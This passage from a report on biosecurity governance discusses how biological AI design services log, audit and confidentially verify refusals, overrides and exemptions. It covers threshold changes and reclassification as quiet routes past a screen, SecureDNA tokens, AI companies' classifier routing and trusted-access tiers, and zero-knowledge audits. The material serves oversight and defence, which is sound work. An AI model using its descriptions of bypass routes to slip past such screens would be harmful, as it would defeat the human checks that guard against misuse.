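Reviewers also rely on statistics about their tools. If the service's managers want a stricter screen, for example, somebody may object that it will block honest researchers. BioFirewall's screen refused none of the 288 legitimate research plans its developers ran through it, which seems to answer that objection.

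Zero refusals in a sample don't prove a rate of zero, so they calculated an upper bound. If the true refusal rate is p, the chance that n independent plans all get through is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = 288:   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/288) = 1.03%
n = 3:     p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3)   = 63.2%
```

The second line is there because the developers had generated the plans from three templates. Of the 288 plans, 280 were for switching off a single gene and differed only in the gene's name. Seven were for large deletions and differed only in length, and one was for a mouse disease model. If the screen accepts one of the single-gene plans, it will probably accept most of the others, so 280 acceptances are much weaker evidence than they would be if the plans were unrelated. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues report both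 bounds, say that the effective number of independent plans is closer to three, and claim no guarantee for real use.

A risk review that quoted "false refusals below 1.03%" without mentioning the templates would mislead readers, even though the figure is accurate. The entry needs to state, next to the result, how many cases were tested, where they came from, how they differed from one another and which version of the tool they went through. It should also include failures found outside the test. The developers found two kinds of wording outside the 288 plans that led to false refusals, and corrected both.

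Stated confidence is worth logging for similar reasons. In a separate set of decisions, BioFirewall was right in all 248 high-confidence cases, 69% of 490 moderate-confidence cases and one of ten low-confidence cases. A record containing only "allow" would not show which of these groups a decision belonged to.

### What the law requires operators to keep

None of the rules in the table below requires everything in entry 4, and most of the rules apply to companies that make DNA rather than those that run biological AI tools.

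| Rule | Standing in early December 2026 | Records | Retention | Tamper evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health department guidance, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes, five kinds | Three years, or longer if the burden is acceptable | No |
| White House screening framework, 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 | Yes, of purchases | Three years | No |
| National screening policy under Executive Order 14292 | In force by stages until October 2027 | Yes | Eight years | None in the published summaries |
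| California's AB 1864 | Signed 30 September 2026 | Yes, through the 2024 framework | Three years, through the framework | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems only, with a start date under revision | Yes, automatic logs | Six months | No |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | In force for records under FDA rules | Governs records that other rules require | As long as those rules require | In part: changes must leave the old text readable |

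HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) comes closest to describing the content of a risk review. It covers both screening and record-keeping, and its companion guide lists what suppliers should keep: customer orders; their screening protocols; every match, even when they accepted the order; any follow-up checks, whether or not they filled the order; and the final outcome of each order of concern, with the reasoning behind it. The guide gives eight years as an example of a longer retention period. It recommends that suppliers protect their systems against intruders but does not cover detecting changes made by their own staff. ASPR, the office responsible, still had the guidance on its website in September 2026.

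The 2024 *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the White House science office (OSTP), directed federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed its practices. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, which NTI says was 15 months late.

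Under the old framework, suppliers reported suspicious orders themselves. Under the new policy, the screening services, which the standards institute NIST must verify, will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. If a supplier lost or altered its own record of a flag, there would still be a second record outside its control. This could do more to keep records complete than the policy's eight-year retention rule.

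How well this works depends partly on money and staff. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to greatly increase institutional biosafety officers' workload. Suppliers often rely on those officers' signed approvals, and an overloaded officer is more likely to sign without writing down reasons.

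California's law covers buyers that the federal policy does not. According to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in the state must follow the 2024 framework, as revised that September, and post a public statement that they do. The penalty is up to $5,000 a day. Most Californian bills take effect on the following 1 January (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026).

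California has thus written into law a framework that the federal government replaced five weeks later. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) analyses a May version of the bill, which treats "should" in the framework as a requirement and gives later federal revisions no effect unless the legislature adopts them. If those clauses survived into the final text, a Californian supplier will have to keep records for three years for all customers and for eight years for federally funded ones. Keeping all records for eight years is simpler than sorting orders by how the customer is funded.

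NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that AI company heads, life scientists and former White House officials signed a letter dated 3 June 2026 calling for compulsory screening and records.

The EU AI Act is the only law in the table written for AI systems. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs described in Article 12 for at least six months, as far as they control them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing and border control, but not biological design, and the Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. A protein-design service will therefore usually fall outside these articles. The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European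 Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so an operator covered by the articles would need to check the date in the current text.

Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, suggest treating AI systems for biological design as high-risk and requiring logs of their biologically relevant outputs. They reviewed Africa's continental frameworks and the biosafety and AI policies of selected countries, including South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia, and found none that explicitly requires researchers to disclose AI-assisted design. Biosafety committees there typically ask about the organism, the staff and the laboratory procedures, so a committee could approve a project without learning that an AI tool had proposed the sequence. Masisi and colleagues chose documents for relevance and did not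 attempt a complete survey, so they may have missed a rule elsewhere on the continent.

They also describe projects in which the design happens in one country, the DNA synthesis in another and the experiments in a third. The committee's approval may then be the only document the supplier sees. If the committee's form had two more lines, one for the AI tools used and one for the design service's case number, the supplier would know that other records exist and whom to ask for them.

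## Overrides and exemptions: recording when a safeguard is set aside

The vaccine team's risk review recommended waiting, the service refused the request, and a manager released the design anyway. The manager could have released the same design in at least four other ways, most of which would have recorded neither a refusal nor an override in the log. An operator therefore needs to define the kinds of exception before it can count them.

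### Five ways past a safeguard

| Kind | What somebody changes | What it covers | How the case looks in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The outcome of one case, after the safeguard has given a result | One request | A refusal, then a release |
| Exemption | The rules for a named party, in advance | That party's requests, within limits | A request and a release |
| Emergency bypass | Whether the safeguard runs, or whether staff wait for it | Whatever arrives in the meantime | A release with no screening result |
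| Changed threshold | The score a design needs in order to pass | Every customer | An ordinary pass |
| Reclassified request | The request's category, and so the rule that applies | One request | An ordinary pass in another category |

Any of the five can be legitimate, since screens make mistakes and outbreaks happen. But some attract less attention than others, so people have a reason to choose those labels. Suppose the service's screen scores each design for safety from 0 to 100 and passes scores of 70 or higher. The vaccine team's designs usually score about 65, so the screen usually flags them.

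A manager who is tired of these flags lowers the threshold to 60 for the team's account. The flags stop, and the monthly count of overrides falls. This change is an exemption for one customer, though the manager may call it tuning, and it needs a reason, limits and an expiry date.

A manager might lower the score needed to pass screening from 70 to 60 for all users overnight, then restore it the next morning. If only one design scored between 60 and 70 in that time, the manager has in effect overridden the screen for that design. An auditor can detect this by applying both thresholds to every request from that period and listing those whose result changes. This works only if the service kept the scores and every dated version of its settings.

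Reclassification is harder to judge. A reviewer moves the team's request from "viral protein" to "vaccine component", a category the service doesn't hold for review, but the first label may have been wrong. The service could show the design to a second reviewer without the customer's name and ask which category fits. Until the second reviewer agrees with the new category, a reclassification that follows a flag should count as an override.

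Temporary or one-off exceptions can also become standing exemptions. If the service lets outbreak research skip the screen in April and nobody has ended the arrangement by October, anyone can still skip the screen by writing "outbreak" on a request. Twelve overrides for the same team and the same reason also amount to an exemption, but one with no set limits.

In most of these cases, a release counts as an exception if the service would not have released the same design to a stranger under the rules in force a week earlier. The log should name the person who made the exception, whichever setting they used.

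Changes to a safeguard that apply to everyone can still be large. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, using a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained it. In the company's tests, the change cut these diversions by about 85%. The post gives no matching figure for harmful requests and states only that the new classifier would still generally catch them. To see what the change let through, an auditor would need both versions of the classifier and the test results for each.

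### Entry 6, as it should have been

The manager's entry in the vaccine team's log gave the reason as "customer deadline". Had the service used a stricter form, entry 6 might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry 6 |
|---|---|
| Kind | Override: release after a refusal |
| Original result | Score of 65 against a threshold of 70 (entry 2); refusal (entry 5); hashes of both entries |
| Design | Case 413, hash of the file |
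| Authority | Review policy 3.2, section 6: a duty manager may release after a refusal, with a second signature |
| Reason | The biosafety committee's approval, missing from the risk review, does exist |
| Evidence | Copy of the approval; note of a call to the committee on 10 March |
| Signatures | The duty manager; the head of biosafety |
| Scope | This file, to the named team, once |
| Expiry | 17 March 2026, if the service has not released the file by then |
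| Outside notice | Sent to the regulator on 10 March |
| Later review | 10 April 2026, by someone who signed neither this entry nor the risk review |

When someone overrides a safeguard, the original result has to stay in the log. In some case-management software, clicking "release" changes the status from "refused" to "approved", which erases the refusal. In the log described here, the override entry includes the hashes of the flag and the refusal, so nobody can replace either with a milder version unnoticed.

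The reason recorded for an override should address the grounds for the refusal. R-07 had recommended waiting because nobody outside the team had confirmed that the project existed, and a deadline is irrelevant to that. If the form had required evidence, the manager would have gone to the committee, which had already approved the project. R-07 could then have corrected the risk review on Tuesday, and the service might not have needed an override.

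Both people sign the same text, including the hash of the design and the result they are setting aside, so neither can later claim to have agreed to something else. The second person should not report to the first or share a sales target with them. If the second person refuses to sign, the log should record the refusal too. Otherwise a manager could ask one colleague after another until someone agreed, and the record would show only that person's approval. The release program can require two signatures made with different keys, but someone who holds both keys could make both signatures.

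The notice to the regulator can consist of just a case number, a time and the word "override", so it need not reveal the design. Its main use is at the end of the year, when the regulator can compare the number of notices with the number of overrides in the log.

The later review checks whether the evidence held up and whether the team kept to the conditions. It needs a set date because people rarely review a case that seems to have gone well.

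### Signing before release, or after

An operator cannot retrieve a design once the customer has the file, so both signatures should normally come before the file is sent. When an operator stops a design that passed every check, the second signature can wait until the next morning, because a mistaken stop delays the customer by a few days and the service can undo it.

Real emergencies are probably rarer than they feel. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, has a 100 Days Mission to speed up their development. An hour spent finding a second signatory is about 0.04% of 100 days. With a second signatory on call at night, a service would seldom have to break the rule to act quickly.

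For the remaining cases, the service could allow one person to release a design under these conditions:

- Somebody with no part in the case has declared the emergency, and the log gives its start and end.
- The first approver signs before the release, as usual.
- The release covers as little as will do. Access to a hosted tool is better than a file, because the operator can withdraw it.
- The second person signs or objects within 24 hours.

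If the second person objects, the operator withdraws whatever access it still can and tells the regulator. If the second person does not respond within the 24 hours, the alarm should go off at the regulator, because the regulator already has notice of the override and the operator's staff may prefer not to pursue it.

### Refusals that nobody may override

BioFirewall, the screen for genome-editing plans by Mahaboob Ali and colleagues, is stricter because no access tier can unlock a plan it refuses. If it flags a plan, it releases the plan with a review when it has verified the user, and otherwise holds it. If it would allow a plan but its confidence in that verdict is low, it moves the verdict one step towards caution.

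If nobody can override a refusal to release a design, a customer gains nothing by bribing or flattering a manager, and a famous laboratory gets the same answer as an unknown one. Auditing is also simpler, because any release after a refusal breaks the rule and auditors don't have to weigh the reasons for it.

The drawback is that an honest researcher whose plan the screen refuses by mistake would have to wait for the developers to change the program, as they did to fix the false refusals they found. Nobody knows how often such mistakes would happen in practice, because the legitimate plans in BioFirewall's test were so similar.

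If overrides are banned, a manager who wants to get around a refusal might change the threshold instead. The operator still sets BioFirewall's thresholds and assigns access tiers, and the developers exclude those settings from their security claims. A system that bans overrides therefore needs a tamper-evident log of its settings as well as its decisions.

Broad refusals block a lot of ordinary science. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The company still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design in Fable 5 and acknowledges that professional biologists cannot yet use the model for their research.

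A short list of absolute refusals still seems defensible for designs that could kill very many people and that few laboratories have any reason to request. A researcher's stated purpose should not override these refusals. But if the researcher shows that the screen wrongly flagged a harmless design, the operator should correct the result, because another expert can check the evidence without trusting the researcher.

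### SecureDNA's exemption tokens

SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders without learning what they contain, has exemptions built in. A laboratory that studies a listed pathogen would otherwise get a match on every relevant order. As Sherman and colleagues reconstruct it, an exempted order goes through these steps:

1. A biosafety officer signs a token, a small file that lists the sequences the customer may order. It also names an authenticator device, such as a YubiKey, that produces one-time codes.
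2. The customer sends the supplier the order, the token and a fresh code.
3. The supplier's software puts the order through the usual disguise-and-key process, then does the same with the sequences on the token.
4. The software sends the results to the hazard database, along with the token and the code.
5. The database asks a separate service whether the code is valid for that device at that time.
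6. If it is, the database reports any matches and marks the ones that the token permits.
7. The supplier decides whether to fill the order.

A SecureDNA exemption token lists the sequences it covers, which is much harder to interpret broadly than a project title such as "influenza research". The token has start and end dates, and SecureDNA's administrators can revoke it early. Someone who copies the token file also needs the associated device to use it.

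The holder can pass on part of the permission. Suppose the officer gives the head of a laboratory a token for ten sequences. The head can issue a colleague a sub-token for two of them, but cannot add sequences outside the original ten. Issuing sub-tokens requires a key in the original token, so the officer can prevent it by leaving the key out.

The token has no field for the officer's reason and requires only one officer's signature. The institution's log would have to supply the reason, a second signature, and a hash of the token so that a reader can match the log entry to the token.

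Sherman and colleagues conclude from their security analysis, presented at a conference in February 2026, that permission for any exception should be bound to the order and session it serves. Version 1.1.0 of SecureDNA adopted the connection protocol they had proposed. The supplier's software and the server now each sign a summary of both parties' credentials and the current session, so each can confirm the other's identity. The change took about five lines of code, and Sherman and colleagues used a protocol-analysis program to prove that it works in their model. The same version introduced the optional screening receipts.

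The two signatures on the vaccine team's override meet this standard, because they cover the hash of one file.

### How AI developers exempt biologists

The large AI companies now routinely grant exemptions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, which involve work that could be used for good or harm. The company reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use before granting access. It still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors use.

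In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and in May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access for developers of defensive tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists CEPI, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening for DNA orders, among those receiving or using access. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, work that makes a pathogen more harmful), and the company can narrow or revoke access.

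The most detailed terms are in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the company's mainline models. A customer may use the access only for the work described in its approved application. The customer declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, separation of duties for privileged roles, and a named person who oversees the access. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

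Those are sensible controls for any exemption, but they all bind the customer. The terms don't require two people at OpenAI to approve an application, or require the company to tell an outsider when it grants, widens or ends access.

Anthropic builds its exemptions into separate products. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through trusted access programmes. One of these, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives biologists more permissive safeguards for their work. In describing its ASL-3 protections, which are measures for its more dangerous models, Anthropic also says that it gives some users models whose output the usual classifiers do not restrict.

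With this arrangement, an exempted request may produce no flag, and so no override. The model's name may be the only sign of the exemption. A log therefore has to record which safeguards were active for each request and which decision entitled the user to that set of safeguards.

The companies' published retention periods are short. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The new US policy sets a retention period of eight years for DNA suppliers. Thirty days may be enough to catch misuse in progress, but if the company kept nothing longer, a reviewer examining a March exemption in June could not see what the user had done with it.

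OpenAI promises to support independent evaluations and to publish high-level findings and methods where this creates no hazard. Neither its action plan nor its access terms commit it to letting outsiders examine its decisions on applications, or to publishing how many it approves or refuses and how many approvals it later revokes. Anthropic's August post gives reasons for changing safeguards for all users but no criteria for individual exemptions.

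In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue that the public record should show who checked the results of such programmes and why access terms changed or stayed the same. They also ask who counts as a trusted defender. If companies favour prestigious institutions and existing government partners, they may leave out public-health laboratories in the regions most exposed to outbreaks. An auditor could look for that pattern only if the companies kept the refused applications.

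### What hospitals have measured

Nobody has published data on biosecurity overrides comparable to the data from medicine, the nearest field with good numbers. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn that it could harm the patient, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 drug interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Physicians overrode 6,551 of them, or 92%. In 33% of the overrides, the physician promised to monitor the patient, and in another 27% to adjust the dose, as the alert recommended. So in about three-fifths of the overrides, the physician kept the drug but accepted the advice. Someone would still have to check that the monitoring took place.

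Override rates differ widely between hospitals. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* covers 46,212 medication alerts, also in Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 22% of alerts in the emergency room, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients. The article cites rates of 49% to 96% from other recent studies.

False alarms explain part of the high override rates. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how they can lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. The software may also be at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* includes a reminder that went off by accident whenever an outpatient doctor opened a patient's record, so doctors were right to override it.

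Breaking the rate down can change its meaning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%:

| Group | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75 | 3 (4%) |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 523 (52%) |
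| Rheumatology | 112 | 64 (57%) |
| Patient had taken such a drug before | 1,412 | 845 (60%) |
| All other patients | 949 | 37 (4%) |

Emergency doctors overrode a far smaller share of alerts than rheumatologists did, but the last two rows show an equally large gap between patients who had taken one of these painkillers before and those who hadn't. Doctors in a department that sees many long-term users will probably override more alerts, however careful they are.

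These counts do not show what share of overrides were appropriate. Another clinician would have to review each patient's record and judge the decision. The painkiller alerts give an indirect sign that clinicians were using judgement, since they overrode 39% of alerts for patients who break the drugs down somewhat slowly but 30% for the slowest group, who are at greater risk.

Alert fatigue probably affects biosecurity reviewers too, because a reviewer who has cleared a hundred harmless flags will expect the next one to be harmless. But override rates from medicine don't apply to biosecurity. A doctor usually overrides an alert alone, on their own prescription, and may see the patient again and learn from a mistake. A biosecurity reviewer judges a stranger's request and may never learn what happened to the design. The stranger may also be lying, which is a much smaller problem with drug-interaction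 alerts.

### Reading 140 overrides

Another hypothetical service received 10,000 requests in three months. Its screen flagged 200, and four approvers released 140 of those. At this service, a flag blocks the design unless an approver overrides it, whereas at the vaccine team's service a flag only triggers a risk review, and a release that the review supports is an ordinary approval. Two services could therefore make the same decisions but report override rates of 0% and 70%, so an override rate should be published with the service's policy on flags.

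| Approver | Flags | Overrides | False match | Purpose confirmed | Urgent | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64 (80%) | 56 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 36 (60%) | 12 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 38 (95%) | 6 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| D | 20 | 2 (10%) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 140 (70%) | 75 | 33 | 13 | 19 |

The overall rate of 70% isn't alarming in itself. If only one of the 200 flagged requests had a bad purpose, perfect approvers would have identified and stopped that one and released the other 199.

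Most of Approver A's overrides are recorded as false matches, which suggests a problem with the screen. If 50 of the 56 came from one faulty entry in the hazard list, correcting it would leave the service with 150 flags and 90 overrides, and everyone would have more time for the remaining cases. A may also have learned that "false match" closes a case fastest, so a second expert should recheck some of the designs.

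B relies mainly on confirmed purposes. An auditor can check whether the log contains the confirmations and whether they came from someone other than the customer.

Approver C released 38 of 40 flagged designs and gave "urgent" or "other" as the reason for 28 of them. If the service assigned flags at random and every approver had a 70% chance of overriding each one, C would override 38 or more about once in 10,000 times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but C may work the night shift and get the emergencies, just as some hospital departments get the long-term painkiller users. The auditor should check who the customers were and read what C wrote under "other".

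D may get the hardest cases, or may be turning away legitimate researchers because nobody at the service has ever got into trouble for a refusal, so D's 10% is not necessarily the safest record of the four. The only way to tell is to review the 18 refused requests.

Suppose all of C's 38 overrides were for one customer, and the service responds by granting that customer an exemption. If the same requests arrive in the next three months, the screen will raise 162 flags and the approvers will override 102 of them. The override rate will fall from 70% to 63%, although the same designs go out. To notice this, the auditor needs to know how many requests passed under each exemption, bypass, threshold change and reclassification in the same period.

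## Confidentiality: letting outsiders check records they may not read

An auditor counting those other routes past the screen needs records that the service has good reason to keep from most people. The vaccine team's design may be worth patenting, and the identity check contains a named scientist's details. The risk review describes how somebody could misuse the design, and the more carefully R-07 wrote it, the more it would help someone who wanted to.

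*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, calls this last kind of material an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread may cause harm or help someone cause it. A whole log can be more hazardous than any single entry, because a reader can infer roughly what the screen will allow from a few hundred refusals and releases.

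An operator could also misuse confidentiality to hide embarrassing records. The reason "customer deadline" in entry 6 is embarrassing but would not help anyone make a weapon, yet a manager could mark it as hazardous. In RAND's process, researchers rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales and repeat the assessment when the project ends. The organisation's leaders and an independent review body check the ratings. A biosecurity service could treat its log similarly. Whoever writes an entry would propose who may read each field, and somebody with no part in the case would confirm or change that.

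### Four kinds of reader

| Reader | What they need to establish | What they see of case 413 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The log exists, only grows, and has outside reviewers | Checkpoints, and one more override in a yearly total |
| The customer | The service followed its own rules | Its own request and identity check; the refusal and the general ground for it; the release and its conditions |
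| An accredited reviewer | The decisions were reasonable | All eight entries, with codes in place of names, and the design itself only if the judgement depends on it |
| Government | Whether anyone broke the law or poses a threat | Notice of the override at the time; the whole record, with names, in an investigation |

The customer does not see the screen's score, because a dishonest customer could use it to learn how close each attempt came to passing.

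Government agencies also need different information. The FBI, which will receive flagged orders under the new US policy, needs the customer's name and the sequence. NIST will test screeners and suppliers with simulated bad orders, according to NTI, and can do so without knowing any real customer's identity.

### What a plain hash gives away

The service might not satisfy all four groups by publishing a hash of each entry instead of its text, because although nobody can reverse a hash, anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. If an entry consists of a scientist's name and the university has 5,000 staff, an outsider can hash all 5,000 names in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

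*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness for short DNA sequences. Longer designs are harder to guess, but a rival may already know the starting sequence. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with one substitution and about 16 million with two, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in well under a minute.

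The Merkle proofs described earlier can leak in this way too. To show the university that entry 6 was in the log, the service also sent L5, the hash of entry 5, which records the refusal. The university was not supposed to read entry 5 in full, but if the entry is short and follows a standard form, the university can guess the wording, hash the guess and compare the result with L5.

A keyed hash stops outsiders from guessing what was hashed, but anyone who checks the hash needs the key, and with the key they can guess too. SecureDNA divides its key among several servers for this reason. The problem is easier to solve for a log, because its operator only has to reveal particular entries to particular people.

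### Sealing an entry and opening it later

A commitment is a value that fixes a record's contents without revealing them. The service picks a fresh random number r, 32 bytes long, and computes:

`c = H(r || record)`

The log holds c, and the service keeps r and the record elsewhere. A person who guesses the record correctly still cannot confirm the guess without r.

The toy hash from earlier shows how this hides the record. It multiplies r by seven, adds the record, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. If the override is recorded as 54 and r is 31, the commitment is 77. An outsider who sees 77 learns nothing about the record, because every possible record has some r that gives 77. For example, a record of 55 with an r of 17 does.

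The toy version has a serious defect for the same reason. The service could commit to 54 in March and claim in June that the record was 55. A real commitment must also prevent whoever made it from switching to a different record later. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second record and random number that give the same c.

To open entry 6 to a reviewer, the service sends its text, its random number r6, and the same three hashes as before. The reviewer calculates:

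```
c6   = H(r6 || entry 6)
L6   = H(c6)
H5-6 = H(L5 || L6)
H5-8 = H(H5-6 || H7-8)
Root = H(H1-4 || H5-8)
```

If the root matches the reviewer's checkpoint, this is the entry the service logged. L5 now reveals nothing, because it covers a commitment instead of guessable text.

The service can also commit to each field separately, so that a reviewer could read the reason and the signatures while the design stays sealed. The stricter form for entry 6 has 11 fields, so it needs 11 random numbers, or 352 bytes. The operator's policy must specify in advance which fields each kind of reader may open, because otherwise the service could open only the fields that make it look good.

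Anyone who steals r6 can again test guesses about entry 6. Using the same r for two entries is nearly as bad, since a reviewer who opens one can test guesses about the other. If the service loses r6, it can no longer prove what the entry contained, and a manager might delete r6 deliberately to prevent that proof. A sensible precaution is to split a backup of the random numbers among three outside parties so that any two can restore them but none can read anything alone.

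Commitments also make it harder to match records between organisations. The service and a DNA supplier will have different commitments to the same design because each chose its own random number, r. An auditor needs both numbers to compare the commitments, so each organisation should store its r with the file.

### Deleting from a log that only grows

European privacy law, the GDPR, limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and in some circumstances lets people have their data erased. A hash chain fails its checks if anybody removes an entry. To satisfy both, the service can keep its text in an ordinary database and put only commitments in the log. When the retention period for case 413 ends, its staff would:

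1. delete the text, including backups and any copies that reviewers hold;
2. destroy the random numbers, including the outside parties' shares;
3. add a log entry giving the case number, the rule that allowed the deletion and the name of the person who carried it out.

The old commitments stay in place, so every checkpoint still verifies. Without the new entry, a manager could destroy r6 a week before an inspection and claim it was done for privacy. If the service cannot open a commitment whose retention period has not ended, the reviewer should treat the record as missing.

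Some designs put encrypted text in the log and destroy the key later. This is riskier because anyone who copied the log still has the encrypted text and could read it if someone later breaks the cipher. Europe's privacy regulators warned in their 2025 draft guidance on blockchains that even the best encryption "will be overtaken by time if the blockchain is retained indefinitely", as quoted in PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*. The final version changed very little, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

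It is less clear whether destroying r counts as erasure in law. The European Data Protection Board's final *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) describe commitments as a way to protect confidentiality while the original data stay off the chain. They strongly discourage storing personal data on the chain as plain text. Most biosecurity operators would each run a chain for their own use. Parts of the guidance do not apply to such chains, but the GDPR still does.

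PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the guidelines class even a salted hash, one made with an added random value, as personal data. The guidelines deal separately with commitments that hide their contents perfectly. The toy commitment does this, because once r is gone, 77 fits every possible record equally well. A SHA-256 commitment lacks that guarantee because its secrecy depends on nobody being able to search through all the possible random numbers. That is a safe assumption today, but it might not satisfy a regulator.

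In a report on its public consultation, the EDPB (2026) turned down requests to recognise particular cryptographic techniques as fully compliant, so an operator cannot establish compliance just by adopting an approved technique.

Retention periods can conflict as well. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants. Such a supplier would also have to meet the new US policy's eight-year retention rule. Under the GDPR, a legal duty justifies keeping personal data only if it comes from EU or member-state law. The supplier would need another ground, such as its legitimate interests, and would have to argue that eight years is necessary. A European screening law with its own retention period would remove much of the doubt.

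### Proving that the service kept a rule

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether every release after a flag has two sign-offs. The service could open all the flagged cases, but the regulator's staff would then see a large collection of sensitive designs. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For this statement, it would work as follows:

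1. The service and the regulator agree on a short program that reads the whole log and recomputes its root. Wherever it finds a flag followed by a release, it looks for two valid signatures on that design, from different people on an approved list, both logged before the release.
2. The service runs the program on its private entries and random numbers.
3. Proving software turns that run into a proof.
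4. The regulator's software checks the proof against the program, the approved list and a root from a checkpoint that the regulator already holds.

The service cannot run the program on a cleaned-up log, because the root would not match. The proving software writes the run as a very long list of equations between hidden numbers, encoded so that one false equation causes errors almost everywhere a checker might look. A few random checks are then enough to expose a false claim. The software also masks the numbers so that the checks reveal nothing about them. The vaccine team's original log records that the manager released the design alone, so the service could not have produced this proof from it.

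Checking a proof takes few resources. *Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026) describes a design for private location searches in which each proof is about 724 bytes. An auditor can verify it offline using a signed receipt, a Merkle path and the server's public key.

Making a zero-knowledge proof takes much more computation than checking one. Proving a SHA-256 hash of 64 bytes takes roughly 25,000 equations. A quarterly log of 30,000 entries at a kilobyte each would take about 14 billion, not counting signature checks, whereas ordinary software could hash the same log in under a second. The service can reduce the work by proving things only about the fields that the rule needs and by using hash functions designed for such proofs. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a framework for proofs about AI systems and concluded that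 full zero-knowledge auditing suits audits on demand. A regulator's request for one proof a quarter would be such an audit.

The method can also help control access. *Prezta* (2026), a design for controlling access to industrial equipment, suggests that a policy could require proof that a request is in the log before granting access. The log's entries could be encrypted, so the company controlling access would not have to read them.

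Proofs about the screen itself also require the operator to commit to its model before seeing the test cases. Otherwise, the operator could prepare a model especially for them. In the audit scheme in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the operator commits to its model, the auditor supplies fresh test cases, and the operator then produces the proof.

Even a perfect proof covers only what is in the log, so it would miss a design sent by private email. It would also accept "customer deadline" as a reason, because the rule only counts signatures.

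A human reviewer would notice that reason at once. The reviewer reads the entries in a secure room, on a computer with no network connection, and leaves all notes behind. Before reading, the reviewer has to compute the log's root and compare it with a checkpoint obtained from outside, since the operator could otherwise supply an edited set of files. But a reviewer cannot be made to forget a dangerous design, and qualified people are scarce. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

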